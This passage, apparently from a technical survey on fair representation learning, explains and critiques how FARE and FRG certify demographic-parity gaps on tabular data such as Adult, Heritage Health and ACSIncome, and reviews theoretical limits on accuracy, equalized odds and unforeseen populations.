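Trying many settings weakens the guarantee if the producer uses the certificates to choose among them. Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the lowest of a hundred is more likely than the others to be wrong in this way. The curves that Jovanović and colleagues plot show the best certificates from many settings, so the 95% guarantee applies to each point separately, not to the whole curve. The producer can correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of trees tried. In the three-value example, allowing for 100 trees would raise the certificate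 from 0.38 to 0.43.

### Results on health and income data

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on Heritage Health, with patients split at age 60, and on ACSIncome, with sex as the protected attribute. For ACSIncome, they used both the California data (about 166,000 training records) and the national data (about 1.4 million). They evaluated each method as Gupta and colleagues did for FCRL, with a small neural network as the downstream classifier.

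FARE balanced accuracy and observed fairness as well as or better than the other methods, which included FCRL, the normalizing flows and the sigmoid metric. In some cases FARE's certificate, which covers every classifier, was lower than the gap of a single classifier trained on another method's representation.

The FARE paper examines one Heritage Health representation in detail. Its certificate was 39.1%, and the neural network trained on it was 79.3% accurate with a parity gap of 26.2%. The paper also reports on 24 other classifiers trained on the same representation, including logistic regression, random forests, single decision trees and larger neural networks. Half were trained to predict the Charlson index accurately and the other half to discriminate, by predicting the patient's age group.

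All 24 classifiers had gaps below 39.1%. This is a useful check on the software, although the certificate doesn't depend on it. The classifiers trained to discriminate formed a separate cluster with large gaps. Some of those trained only for accuracy were also more unfair than the original network.

A guarantee of 39.1% is weak in absolute terms, about the same as the gap of the ordinary classifier in the normalizing-flow experiments. A regulator can therefore be assured only that a consumer who tries to discriminate will produce a gap roughly no larger than one who ignored fairness could have produced with the raw records.

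### New tasks

FARE's trees use the label of a proxy task to determine which differences between people to keep. To test how useful the representations are for other tasks, Jovanović and colleagues used them to predict five groups of medical conditions on Heritage Health that the encoders had not been trained for. For each condition, method and gap limit (0.20 or 0.05), they picked the representation whose trained classifier was most accurate while staying within the limit. The first column below lists the dataset's codes for the conditions, and a dash means that no representation met the limit.

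| Task | Limit on observed gap | FARE's certificate | FARE accuracy | FCRL accuracy | Flows accuracy | Sigmoid metric accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISCHRT | 0.20 | 0.73 | 79.3% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| MISCHRT | 0.05 | 0.57 | 78.7% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| NEUMENT | 0.20 | 0.72 | 73.2% | 72.4% | 71.9% | 76.6% |
| NEUMENT | 0.05 | 0.43 | 72.1% | 71.4% | 71.7% | – |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.20 | 0.55 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.9% | 78.3% |
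| ARTHSPIN | 0.05 | 0.12 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 68.5% | – |
| METAB3 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 69.8% | 69.2% | 75.0% | – |
| METAB3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 66.1% | 65.3% | – | – |
| MSC2A3 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 67.4% | 70.5% | 73.0% | – |
| MSC2A3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 63.0% | – | – | – |

FARE was the only method that met both limits on every task. But its certificates range from 0.12 to 0.73, and most are far above the observed gaps. On the first task, a classifier had a gap of at most 0.05, but the certificate for the representation it was built on doesn't rule out a gap of 0.57.

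Strict certificates greatly reduced accuracy. Pouget and colleagues report that always giving the more common answer would be correct 71.4%, 67.9%, 65.1% and 61.9% of the time on the last four tasks. With a certificate of 0.12, FARE was only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than that on the last three. Classifiers trained on the raw records were between 78% and 82% accurate on all four tasks. A hospital that wanted a guaranteed gap of at most 0.2 would have had to use one of these nearly useless FARE representations.

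Much of the loss comes from training on a single label. When Pouget and colleagues trained FARE directly on each new task, it reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness, so the tasks are not too hard for a fair tree. They also built a version that ignores labels and chooses splits that put similar people in the same leaf, with similarity measured by how far each record lies from the leaf's average. This version did much better on tasks unrelated to the proxy task and worse on closely related ones.

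However, they let the label-free version use between 200 and 12,800 cells, and above 200 they could generally no longer compute the certificate. Keeping enough information for unknown tasks takes many cells, but FARE's calculation needs the number of cells to be small.

### Larger samples and changing populations

More data tightens the certificate without any change to the encoder. Jovanović and colleagues recalculated the certificates for trees from the Californian experiment as if each record had occurred 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times, and the certificates dropped considerably. Copying records adds no information, so these are only the certificates that a larger sample with the same proportions would give. In the three-value example, 32 times as many people would lower the certificate from 0.38 to about 0.31.

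The gain eventually stops, because the certificate can't fall below the worst gap. Jovanović and colleagues doubled the number of records to almost three million by merging two years of national income data, but the accuracy, the observed gaps and the certificates hardly changed. The difference in accuracy between the best tree and a classifier trained on the raw data also stayed the same, at up to 1.5 percentage points, so it probably comes from the limited number of cells.

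Raising the larger group's share to as much as 90%, while keeping the number of records at 49,053, changed the results only slightly, and only for less accurate representations.

Populations also change over time. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015 and tested it on data from 2016, and the results were somewhat worse. They also worsened when up to 10% of the values in the national data were missing and had to be filled in. If the producer knows that each group's distribution over the cells will move by a total variation distance of at most 0.02, it can conclude that the worst gap will grow by at most 0.04. The producer rarely knows the size of a shift in advance, but it can recompute the certificate each year from a new sample without rebuilding the encoder.

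### Other groups and criteria

With more than two groups, the producer has to divide the permitted error among all pairs of groups. Three groups make three pairs, and ten make 45. Jovanović and colleagues tried this on Californian incomes with three racial groups and four income classes. The number of income classes doesn't affect the certificate, because some classifier with only two answers is always at least as unfair as any classifier with more.

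For equalized odds, the producer runs the calculation separately for each true label, which again requires the labels of the consumer's task. On Heritage Health, the certificates were fairly close to the observed values at low accuracy and became much looser at high accuracy.

### What the restriction costs

The certificates are loosest for the most useful representations, which come from accurate trees with more and smaller cells. Jovanović and colleagues name tighter certificates for these representations as a main goal for later work. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues also found that FARE kept actual gaps low but often gave certificates several times the intended limit.

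A small number of cells also limits how much a consumer can learn about anyone. With 200 cells, a record can contain at most 7.6 bits about a person, and with six cells at most 2.6. A bank that uses the six-cell tree has to give the same treatment to all applicants who are over 24, have a degree and work in management, business or science, whatever their savings or debts. The bank may have good reasons, unrelated to sex, to distinguish between them.

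All of FARE's experiments use tables, where a question about a single column can separate people meaningfully. In a photograph, the brightness of one pixel carries almost no information, so a tree of this kind would be a poor encoder. The calculation works with any encoder that has finitely many outputs, so a producer could apply it to clusters of images or texts, but would have to build the clusters with fairness in mind. Jovanović and colleagues grouped the Californian records into 2 to 500 clusters with k-means, a standard method that ignores the protected attribute, and gave everyone in a cluster the same record. They could certify the result, but both the observed gaps and the certificates were much worse than FARE's.

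## FRG: a guarantee at a threshold the user sets

A producer who uses FARE learns the certificate only after building the tree. If a regulator allows a parity gap of at most 0.1, the producer has to try different settings until a tree's certificate falls below that limit. FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees), which Luo and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, starts from the regulator's limit. The user sets a maximum gap ε and a permitted chance of failure δ, and the algorithm returns either an encoder that has passed a statistical test or the message "No Solution Found".

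### What the guarantee means

An encoder is ε-fair if no downstream classifier, on any task, has a parity gap above ε. FRG aims to satisfy

P(the algorithm returns an encoder that is not ε-fair) ≤ δ,

where the probability is over all the datasets that the producer might have drawn. With both numbers set to 0.1, at most one dataset in ten should lead to an encoder whose worst gap exceeds 0.1.

"No Solution Found" counts as a success, because with very few records no useful encoder could pass. δ therefore limits the share of datasets for which the algorithm returns an unfair encoder, not the share of returned encoders that are unfair. With δ at 10%, an algorithm that returned an encoder for only one dataset in ten would meet the limit even if all of those encoders were unfair. If it returned an encoder for 90% of datasets, at most about 11% of those encoders could be unfair.

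A FARE user could get the same kind of guarantee by building one tree and releasing it only if its certificate is at most ε. The main difference is that FRG trains its encoder to meet the threshold.

### Selecting a candidate

In the experiments, FRG used 90% of the training records to select a candidate encoder and kept 10% for the test. The encoder receives both X and S and adds random noise to its output. As in the compression method of Moyer and colleagues, a decoder tries to reconstruct X from Z and S, and a penalty keeps the encoder's outputs close to a standard bell curve. During training, the weight on the fairness constraint increases as long as the encoder violates the constraint. None of this requires labels, although a producer can add a prediction loss for a known task.

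During training, FRG checks the constraint much as the final test does. After each encoder update, it trains an adversary for one to ten steps and computes an upper confidence limit on the adversary's parity gap. Because it repeats this check many times on the same people, the encoder can end up looking fair for them but not for others. FRG therefore requires a safety margin during selection, controlled by an inflation factor α. Luo and colleagues used the Adult dataset to test the effect of α, with a strict threshold of 0.035 and a permitted failure rate of 1%.

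| Inflation factor | Trials that returned a solution | Average AUC | Average parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0% | – | – |
| 1.75 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.25 and above | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Every candidate failed when the margin was too small, while too large a margin let every candidate pass but left them all useless for prediction. The main experiments used a factor of 2.

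The paper's formula for this step seems to be wrong, because multiplying the upper limit on "gap minus ε" by α can't change whether that limit is below zero. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) describes an earlier version of FRG that instead doubles the width of the confidence interval, which does make the constraint stricter.

### The held-out test

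After selection, the encoder is fixed. The producer trains a separate adversary on the selection data to predict S from Z, then tests the encoder on the held-out people.

1. The adversary guesses the group of each held-out person, with 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0.
2. The producer pairs people from group 0 with people from group 1 and subtracts one guess from the other. Each pair gives −1, 0 or 1, and the average over all pairs estimates the adversary's parity gap.
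3. Student's t-distribution gives a confidence interval for this average. With m pairs, the margin on each side is t × (standard deviation) / √m, and each side has a δ/2 chance of error.
4. The encoder passes if neither end of the interval is further than ε from zero.

In the three-value example, an adversary that guesses "group 1" only for the third value makes that guess for 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The differences between paired guesses average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.64. With 1,500 pairs and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.027 and the upper limit is 0.33, so this representation would pass at a threshold of 0.35 and fail at 0.32.

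If the candidate is not ε-fair and the adversary is optimal, the adversary's true gap is above ε. The candidate can then pass only if the upper limit falls below the true gap, which happens with probability at most δ. This proves the guarantee regardless of how the producer found the candidate, though a poor selection method leads to more failed tests.

The t-interval is approximate because it assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable with hundreds of pairs. Luo and colleagues also tried Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need this assumption, but found it too conservative. On Adult, for example, the held-out 10% contains about 2,500 people, some 800 of them women. With 800 pairs and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin alone is 0.087, so no encoder could pass at a threshold of 0.08.

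### Why a failed candidate is not replaced

If the candidate fails, FRG stops, because trying another would create a multiple comparisons problem. If each unfair encoder has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%, even if each is tested on new held-out people. Reusing the same people could raise that chance further, because the producer would learn which encoders look fair on them.

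As with FARE's trees, a producer who plans ten attempts can divide the permitted chance of failure among them, which makes the margin about 57% wider. Tuning the training settings on the test data would cause the same problem, so Luo and colleagues tuned them on additional datasets and then kept them fixed. A producer with only one dataset would have to set aside some records for tuning.

### The parity gap as a covariance

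To describe the optimal adversary, Luo and colleagues proved that the parity gap of a yes-or-no decision depends only on its covariance with the protected attribute. Let π be group 1's share of the population, and let r₀ and r₁ be the rates of positive decisions in the two groups. The average of the product ŶS is πr₁, since the product is 1 only for members of group 1 who get a positive decision. The average of Ŷ is πr₁ + (1 − π)r₀, and the average of S is π. Therefore

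Cov(Ŷ, S) = πr₁ − π[πr₁ + (1 − π)r₀] = π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₀).

The variance of S is π(1 − π). Dividing by it gives

parity gap = |r₁ − r₀| = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S).

In the three-value example, a classifier that accepts only the third value has an average ŶS of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and an average Ŷ of 0.35, so the covariance is 0.25 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing this by the variance of S, which is 0.25, gives 0.30, the worst gap found earlier.

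The variance of S is the same for every classifier, so the adversary with the largest absolute covariance also has the largest parity gap. The adversary with the highest plain accuracy can have a smaller gap. In Adult, 66.8% of people are men. Suppose all women and half of the men have Z = a, and the other men have Z = b. Men are then a slight majority even among people with Z = a, so the most accurate adversary calls everyone a man. Its parity gap and the width of its t-interval are both zero, so the encoder would pass at any threshold. But a classifier that accepts only people with Z = a accepts all women and half of the men, which is a gap of 0.5. To detect this gap, the producer has to choose the adversary by covariance or balanced accuracy.

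With more than two groups, the identity applies to each pair separately. If the two groups make up shares p and q of the population, the gap is the absolute covariance within the pair multiplied by 2 + p/q + q/p. This factor is 4 for groups of equal size and about 28 for groups that make up 52% and 2% of the population, so an error in the covariance changes the gap much more when one group is much smaller than the other.

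### Results on Adult, Health and Income

Luo and colleagues tested FRG on three datasets. Besides the tasks in the table, they trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute itself, as a consumer who wanted to discriminate might.

| Dataset | People | Protected attribute | Ordinary tasks | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 41,000 | Gender | Income | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Heritage Health | 55,000 | Gender | Charlson index; age above 50 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
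| ACSIncome, California | 195,000 | Marital status (five groups) | Income | 0.16 to 0.48 |

For each threshold, the researchers ran every method 20 times on randomly drawn training sets, with a permitted failure rate of 0.1. The six other methods were LAFTR, FCRL, FARE, the information-based methods of Moyer and of Song, and CFAIR, which trains with balanced error rates. These methods have no setting for a maximum gap, so the researchers searched for settings that met each threshold on validation data.

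FRG kept the gap within the threshold in at least 90% of trials, including when classifiers predicted the protected attribute. It also returned a solution at least 90% of the time on every dataset. LAFTR, FCRL, CFAIR and Song's method could meet the thresholds on the validation data but often exceeded them on the test data, even when the task was the same. Moyer's method did well on the main tasks for Adult and Health but failed more often when the task was to predict the protected attribute. Failures were most common at low thresholds.

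Among the methods that reliably stayed within the threshold, FRG tended to have the highest AUC, especially when the threshold was low. Some less reliable methods did better on the known task. On Heritage Health, for instance, FCRL and CFAIR predicted the Charlson index accurately with small gaps, but classifiers that predicted gender from these methods' representations exceeded the thresholds.

The encoders were also tested on a Heritage Health task they had not been trained on, predicting whether a patient was over 50. LAFTR and the methods of Moyer and Song exceeded the thresholds more often on this task than on the Charlson index. FARE, LAFTR and CFAIR, which had been trained on the Charlson labels, had some of the lowest AUCs. FRG can be trained without labels, and adding them improved its predictions only slightly on Adult and Heritage Health. Changing the permitted failure rate from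 0.01 to 0.15 on Adult also made little difference.

The test probably explains little of FRG's advantage, because it rejected at most 10% of candidates. The size of the safety margin doesn't seem to explain it either, since candidates passed equally often when Luo and colleagues varied the inflation factor on Adult with a permitted failure rate of 0.1. Training the encoder to meet the constraint probably matters more. A producer could add the same test to LAFTR or FCRL and release nothing when an encoder fails.

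The thresholds for ACSIncome may be higher because the test is less precise with five groups. FRG calculates an interval for each of the 25 combinations of the adversary's guess and the person's true group, and the two smallest groups each have only about 230 people in the held-out data. If the adversary makes a particular guess for half the people in one of these groups, the margin on that rate is about 0.09.

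### How FRG compares with FARE

FARE also kept the observed gaps within the thresholds, though its certificates were often far above them. Luo and colleagues found that the search for FARE's settings produced the same certificate for several thresholds, and only one to three distinct combinations of accuracy and fairness per dataset. They suggest that FARE's limited number of outputs may be the cause. FRG's outputs are continuous, with 50 numbers per person on Adult and Heritage Health and 100 on ACSIncome.

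FRG's limit can also be closer to the observed gap because it covers less. FARE's certificate accounts for every possible rule on the cells, while FRG's interval bounds the gap of one adversary. In the three-value example, with 3,000 held-out people and 95% confidence, FARE's certificate is 0.42 and FRG's upper limit is 0.33. The 0.33 limit is valid for every classifier here, because a trained adversary can easily find the worst rule when there are only three values. When the representation has 50 continuous numbers, nobody knows whether the adversary has found the worst rule.

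FARE can also certify low thresholds when it has enough data. In Jovanović and colleagues' experiment on Californian incomes, its eight-cell tree had a certificate of 0.041. That experiment had roughly seven times as many training records as the later comparison of FRG and FARE on Adult.

### When the adversary is not optimal

The proof assumes an optimal adversary, but the test uses a trained one, whose gap can be smaller than the largest possible gap. The test therefore establishes only that this adversary's gap is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. A consumer who uses a different kind of model may get a larger gap.

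In practice, FRG therefore doesn't meet FARE's model-free requirement that a certificate cover every downstream classifier. Jovanović and colleagues had also objected to earlier methods that replaced the optimal adversary with a trained neural network, because gradient-based training generally isn't guaranteed to find the optimum. Testing the adversary on held-out people corrects for sampling error but not for a weak adversary.

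Luo and colleagues acknowledge this, listing the optimal adversary among their assumptions and saying that they approximate it with an independently trained model. They also rejected one of Song's information bounds because a weak adversary could make it too low. The 2023 version of FRG avoided the problem by testing an upper bound on mutual information, but that bound was too loose for the method to produce useful representations.

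The actual failure rate can be far higher than δ, the permitted rate. For example, an encoder could give each person one of a million values, with a coin toss deciding which group has each value. An adversary trained on 20,000 people would not have seen the values of about 98% of new people and could only guess their group, so its gap would be about 0.02. With 1,500 held-out pairs, a threshold of 0.08 and a δ of 10%, this encoder would pass about 95% of the time, although the largest gap any adversary could achieve is 1.

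Such a leak is unlikely with the encoder in the experiments, because its noise blurs fine differences between people. Noisy encoders also hid the protected attribute better in the EvalFRL tests. But FRG allows other kinds of encoder, and its proof doesn't rely on the noise.

The results for the strictest setting on Adult raise a further doubt about the adversary. With 800 pairs and a permitted failure rate of 1%, an adversary that answered "man" half the time would have a margin of 0.064, so no encoder could pass at 0.035. Yet every trial with an inflation factor of 2 passed. This could be because the adversary called nearly everyone a man, in which case it could miss a leak like the one with Z = a. The test may instead have averaged the adversary's predicted probabilities rather than its definite guesses, which would also narrow the interval. In the three-value example, those averages differ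 by only 0.13 between the groups, although the worst gap is 0.30. The test may also have used the same people in several pairs, which would make the interval too narrow.

The classifiers that predicted the protected attribute after training provide some reassurance, but they were neural networks of the same general kind as the adversary. A stronger check would be to try predicting the attribute from FRG's representations with decision trees or AutoML.

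### What 20 trials can show

Twenty independent trials are also too few to show with 95% confidence that FRG's violation rate is at most the permitted 10%. Even if none of the trials had a violation, the true rate could be as high as 14%. This bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson formula that Jovanović and colleagues use for FARE's cells, which for zero violations reduces to 1 − 0.05^(1/20). With two violations, the observed rate would be exactly 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 28%. Confirming the 10% limit would take at least 29 trials without a violation.

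The trials were not independent either. Each training set for Adult had about 25,000 people and the whole dataset has only 41,000, so the same people must have appeared in many of the 20 training sets. The violation counts also cover only the classifiers that the researchers trained, so an encoder that allowed some other classifier a larger gap would still have counted as a success.

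## What the theorems rule out: accuracy, error rates and unknown tasks

Larger samples and stronger adversaries would improve the certificates described so far, but would not remove every limit. When base rates differ between groups, parity reduces accuracy however good the encoder is. A guarantee of parity also doesn't extend to error rates, or to populations that the data producer never saw.

### How much accuracy parity costs

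Zhao and Gordon derived the cost from the triangle inequality. Let b₀ and b₁ be the two groups' base rates, r₀ and r₁ the shares of each group that a classifier approves, and e₀ and e₁ its error rates in each group. If the classifier approves 50% of a group in which 60% would repay, it must be wrong about at least 10% of that group. In general, |b₀ − r₀| ≤ e₀ and |b₁ − r₁| ≤ e₁. Going from b₀ to b₁ by way of r₀ and r₁ gives

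|b₀ − b₁| ≤ |b₀ − r₀| + |r₀ − r₁| + |r₁ − b₁| ≤ e₀ + (parity gap) + e₁,

and therefore

e₀ + e₁ ≥ (difference in base rates) − (parity gap).

A classifier's parity gap is never larger than the total variation distance between the groups' representations, so the inequality still holds when that distance replaces the gap. A producer who guarantees a low distance therefore also guarantees that classifiers built on the representations will make at least a certain amount of error.

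The loan applicants from the first section have base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so the error rates of a bank with no parity gap add up to at least 0.2 across the two groups. A bank that knew in advance who would repay could reach this minimum by approving 50 people in each group of 100, refusing ten repayers in group A and accepting ten defaulters in group B.

In the Adult data as Zhao and Gordon prepared them, the base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.197, so at least one group has an error rate of about 10% or more. The loss in overall accuracy can be smaller, because women are only 32.7% of the data. A classifier that made no errors on men and wrongly approved 19.7% of all women would satisfy parity with an overall error of 6.4%. Real income predictors on Adult are already wrong about 14% to 16% of the time.

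This leaves room to improve parity with little loss of accuracy, as Zhao and Gordon's experiment shows. They trained a neural network on the Adult dataset with an adversary attached to its last hidden layer, and gave the adversary increasing weight.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Parity gap | Sum of the groups' error rates | Minimum sum for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
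| 1 | 16.2% | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The network was already making many mistakes, and training could change whom they affected without adding many more. At a weight of 50, error jumped with almost no further gain in parity. The theorem doesn't explain that jump, because the minimum error it requires barely changed.

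Zhao and Gordon also proved that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of three terms: the unavoidable noise in the labels, the total variation distance between the groups, and the disagreement between the best rules for each group. Hiding the protected attribute reduces only the distance. In the experiment, the difference in error rates fell only from 0.115 without an adversary to 0.112 with the adversary at its highest weight.

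### What mistrust costs a well-meaning consumer

The triangle inequality applies to anyone who wants parity, including a bank that holds all the original records. A consumer who receives only the representation Z may also face what McNamara and colleagues call the cost of mistrust. They consider a well-meaning consumer, who weighs accuracy against unfairness.

To see where the cost of mistrust comes from, suppose the consumer's penalty for unfairness is a fixed charge for each approval in the favoured group and a fixed credit for each approval in the other. Approving a person then has a net value to the consumer, positive or negative. Suppose also that the encoder gives the same record to 30 people worth +1 each and 10 people worth −1 each. With the original data, the consumer would approve only the 30 and gain 30. With the merged record, it must approve everyone or no one, so it can gain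 at most 20. The loss of 10 is the smaller of the two totals, 30 and 10. The cost of mistrust is the sum of these losses over all values of Z.

If the producer knows the consumer's task, and the consumer must satisfy exact parity anyway, a producer that does not trust the consumer can enforce parity through the representation without reducing accuracy. Agarwal and Deshpande show this in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2022). Their encoder ranks the members of each group by their probability of a positive label, cuts both rankings at the same percentages, and gives everyone in matching slices the same record. Each slice contains the same share of both groups, so every classifier on Z has a parity gap of zero. The slices also preserve the ranking, so the best classifier on Z is as accurate as the best parity-satisfying classifier on the original data.

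Approving the right percentage of each group can mean separating identical people at random. In one example, half the population is group A, whose members all have the same record and a 75% chance of a positive label. In group B, half the people have that same record and a 50% chance of a positive label, and the other half have a different record and no chance. Without randomness, the only ways to satisfy parity, meaning equal approval rates, are to approve everyone or refuse everyone, and either is wrong half the time. The encoder randomly selects half of group A and combines them with the half of group B that has the same record. Approving this combined group and refusing everyone else is wrong 37.5% of the time.

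Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge that random decisions can be inconsistent for the same person. Their encoder also needs each person's group and the exact probability of the label, which a producer rarely has. A consumer with a different task may find nothing useful in the slices, because the encoder keeps only the ranking for the first task.

### Populations the producer did not foresee

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) shows that a producer cannot guarantee any level of parity without knowing which people a consumer will judge. The result applies to any encoder that uses no randomness and gives at least two people different records.

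The proof uses the fact that some classifier built on such a representation approves some people and refuses others. That classifier must treat some person in one group differently from some person in the other. If half the population is like the first person and half is like the second, the classifier's parity gap is 1. In the three-value example, this would happen at a bank branch whose only applicants were people from group 0 with the first value and people from group 1 with the third.

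The theorem doesn't cover encoders that add noise, and enough noise can limit the parity gap in every population. If the output distributions for any two people are within a total variation distance of 0.1, no classifier built on the representation has a parity gap above 0.1. But no such classifier can have a true-positive rate more than 0.1 above its false-positive rate, so the representation is nearly useless for every task.

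Lechner and colleagues point out that populations change all the time. Applicants differ between university programmes and from year to year, and loan applicants differ between branches and with the size of the loan. They also give the example of a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a branch with 80 and 37 applicants. Changing the sizes of the groups is harmless in itself, because the parity gap compares the shares approved within each group. The danger is that different kinds of people apply within a group. (With so few applicants, chance matters too. If a classifier approves half of each group in the long run, the gap at this branch would have a standard error of about 0.10.)

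On one fixed population, a parity bound can still cover every task. A new task changes only which values the consumer approves, and the total variation distance is already the largest gap in approval rates that any such choice can produce between the groups. Lechner and colleagues agree that parity is possible when the representation's designer has access to a fixed population, but their abstract calls the search for fair representations "basically a futile effort". That is too strong for a producer whose consumers all serve the population it sampled.

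Even then, a consumer may work with only part of that population. Suppose a marketing team drops everyone with the middle value in the three-value example. Of those who remain, 71% of group 0 and 29% of group 1 have the first value, so the worst gap rises from 0.30 to 0.43. If the team selects people by Z alone and keeps a share q of at least one group, the worst gap is at most the original distance divided by q, which here is 0.30/0.7, or 0.43. No such limit applies if people select themselves for reasons that Z doesn't capture, as applicants do.

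### Error rates on unknown tasks

Equalized odds is harder to guarantee because a classifier can violate it when the task changes, even if the population stays the same. The earlier heads-and-tails example showed this for one representation, and a task of the same kind exists for any classifier that approves some but not all members of each group.

Even if the true labels stay the same, a classifier's error rates can differ between groups when the population changes. Lechner and colleagues proved that for any classifier that is not constant, perfect or wrong about everyone, there is a population in which the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates add up to at least 1. Such a classifier always approves some people and refuses others with the same true label, so the proof puts the approved people in one group and the refused people in the other. When group membership makes this impossible,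 the proof uses groups that each have only one true label and counts the undefined error rates as zero.

Their main theorem concerns two tasks on one population. If the two groups have different base rates on at least one task, no representation can allow perfect predictions on both tasks and also guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds on both.

Suppose the first task is to predict who would repay a loan, with base rates of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and the second is to predict who owns a car. In each group, half the repayers and half the defaulters own a car. A bank that approved exactly the car owners would have a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate of 0.5 in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds. But a car insurer that used predicted repayment to guess who owns a car would find 60% of the owners in group A and 40% in group B.

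The general proof applies the same test in both directions. Let t be the share of a group with positive labels on both tasks, s the share with a positive label on the first only, u on the second only, and v on neither. If we use the second task's labels as decisions for the first, equalized odds requires t/s and u/v to be the same in both groups. If we swap the tasks, t/u must also be the same. All four shares, and therefore the base rates, must then be equal across groups.

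The theorem as stated has an exception. If the first task is to predict repayment and the second is to predict default, a representation that reveals only whether someone repays allows perfect predictions on both. Each classifier built on it is right about everyone, wrong about everyone or constant, so it satisfies equalized odds. The shares t and v are zero in this case, so the ratios in the proof no longer determine the base rates.

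No representation can guarantee another criterion, predictive rate parity, even for a single task. This criterion requires people who receive the same decision to be equally likely to have a positive label, whatever their group. But any consumer can approve everyone. If the base rates of repayment are 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, the approved members of group A are then more likely to repay than those of group B.

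A producer can't avoid these problems by checking columns one at a time. Adding a column to Z never lowers the worst unfairness, and two columns that are harmless separately can reveal everything together. Lechner and colleagues showed that, for a consumer who cares only about accuracy, adding the same column to one set of columns can increase unfairness and adding it to another can reduce it. For instance, a lender may wrongly approve one defaulter in each of two equally large groups of defaulters. A new column that corrects only one of these mistakes makes the lender more accurate but makes the false-positive rates unequal.

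### Guarantees for tasks that the representation predicts well

In the task that exploits heads and tails, Z alone is useless for predicting the label. Shen and colleagues excluded such tasks and derived approximate guarantees for the rest, using two conditions on total variation distance. The distance between the groups' representations must be at most α, and the distance between the representations of people with positive labels and those with negative labels must be at least 1 − β. The second condition is equivalent to an optimal balanced accuracy of at least 1 − β/2 on the task, so a low β means that Z predicts the label well.

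A short argument for true-positive rates shows why predictability helps. Suppose some predictor built on Z guesses the label with error rates e₀ and e₁ in the two groups, and a bank uses any other classifier on Z. The share of people whom the bank approves and the predictor labels positive differs between the groups by at most α, because Z determines both answers. Replacing the predicted label with the true one changes the difference by at most e₀ + e₁. If both groups have the same base rate b, the true-positive rates therefore differ by at most

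(α + e₀ + e₁) / b.

When α and both error rates are 0.05 and the base rate is 0.5, the limit is 0.30. Unequal base rates add another term.

Shen and colleagues computed the tightest possible limits. They proved that a representation with only eight values can produce the worst case for the gap in true-positive rates, the gap in false-positive rates, and the average of the two. Three binary properties identify each value: whether the classifier approves it, which group has it more often, and which label goes with it more often. Finding the maximum is then a linear program with 32 unknown probabilities, which a computer solves quickly. For three measures of miscalibration, which compare how often each group has a particular combination of score and true label, the worst case needs up to 16 values and the linear program has 64 unknown probabilities. The seventh criterion is the parity gap, which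 is at most α.

If α and β are both zero, all seven measures are zero. This is possible only when the groups have equal base rates, because identical representations can't perfectly predict different base rates. For unequal base rates, Shen and colleagues proved a lower bound on β that depends on α, but it can be weak. For the loan applicants with exact parity, their bound is 0.04. Zhao and Gordon's inequality gives a bound of 0.2, and the bank that approves 50 people from each group attains it.

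The table gives the computed limits and the observed values for two of their encoders, which were trained without the task's labels. MPI3D consists of photographs of objects on a robotic arm. The object's colour is the protected attribute and the background colour is the label, and the two are independent.

| Measure | Adult, limit | Adult, observed | MPI3D, limit | MPI3D, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
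| Parity gap | 0.146 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Gap in true-positive rates | 1 | 0.038 | 0.106 | 0.004 |
| Gap in false-positive rates | 0.526 | 0.010 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Average miscalibration | 0.292 | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.019 |

The limits are informative on MPI3D, where the representation predicted the background with a balanced accuracy of 96.1%. On Adult, balanced accuracy for income was only 68.1%, and the limit for true-positive rates doesn't rule anything out. Shen and colleagues concede that some of these guarantees aren't very useful.

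The limits also depend on estimates from trained networks. Using a trained classifier's accuracy for β is safe, because the optimal classifier is at least as accurate. But a trained adversary can give a value of α that is too low, as with LAFTR and FRG. The guarantees also assume that the population doesn't shift, and only a consumer with labels can check β. Shen and colleagues reply that people are unlikely to deploy predictions on tasks where Z predicts poorly. That is reasonable to expect of a consumer who wants accuracy, but a consumer who wants to discriminate doesn't need accurate predictions.

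### Parity and equal error rates together

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, considered representations Z that have the same distribution in every group, both overall, which gives parity, and among people with the same true label, which gives equalized odds. If base rates differ between the groups, such a representation carries no information about the label.

The proof uses the law of total probability. Let qᵧ(z) be the probability of value z among people with label y, which by assumption is the same in both groups. A group with base rate b then has the value z with probability b q₁(z) + (1 − b) q₀(z). Subtracting one group's probability from the other's gives

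(b₀ − b₁) (q₁(z) − q₀(z)),

which must be zero because the groups have the same overall distribution. Since the base rates differ, q₁(z) = q₀(z) for every value, so people with positive and negative labels look alike.

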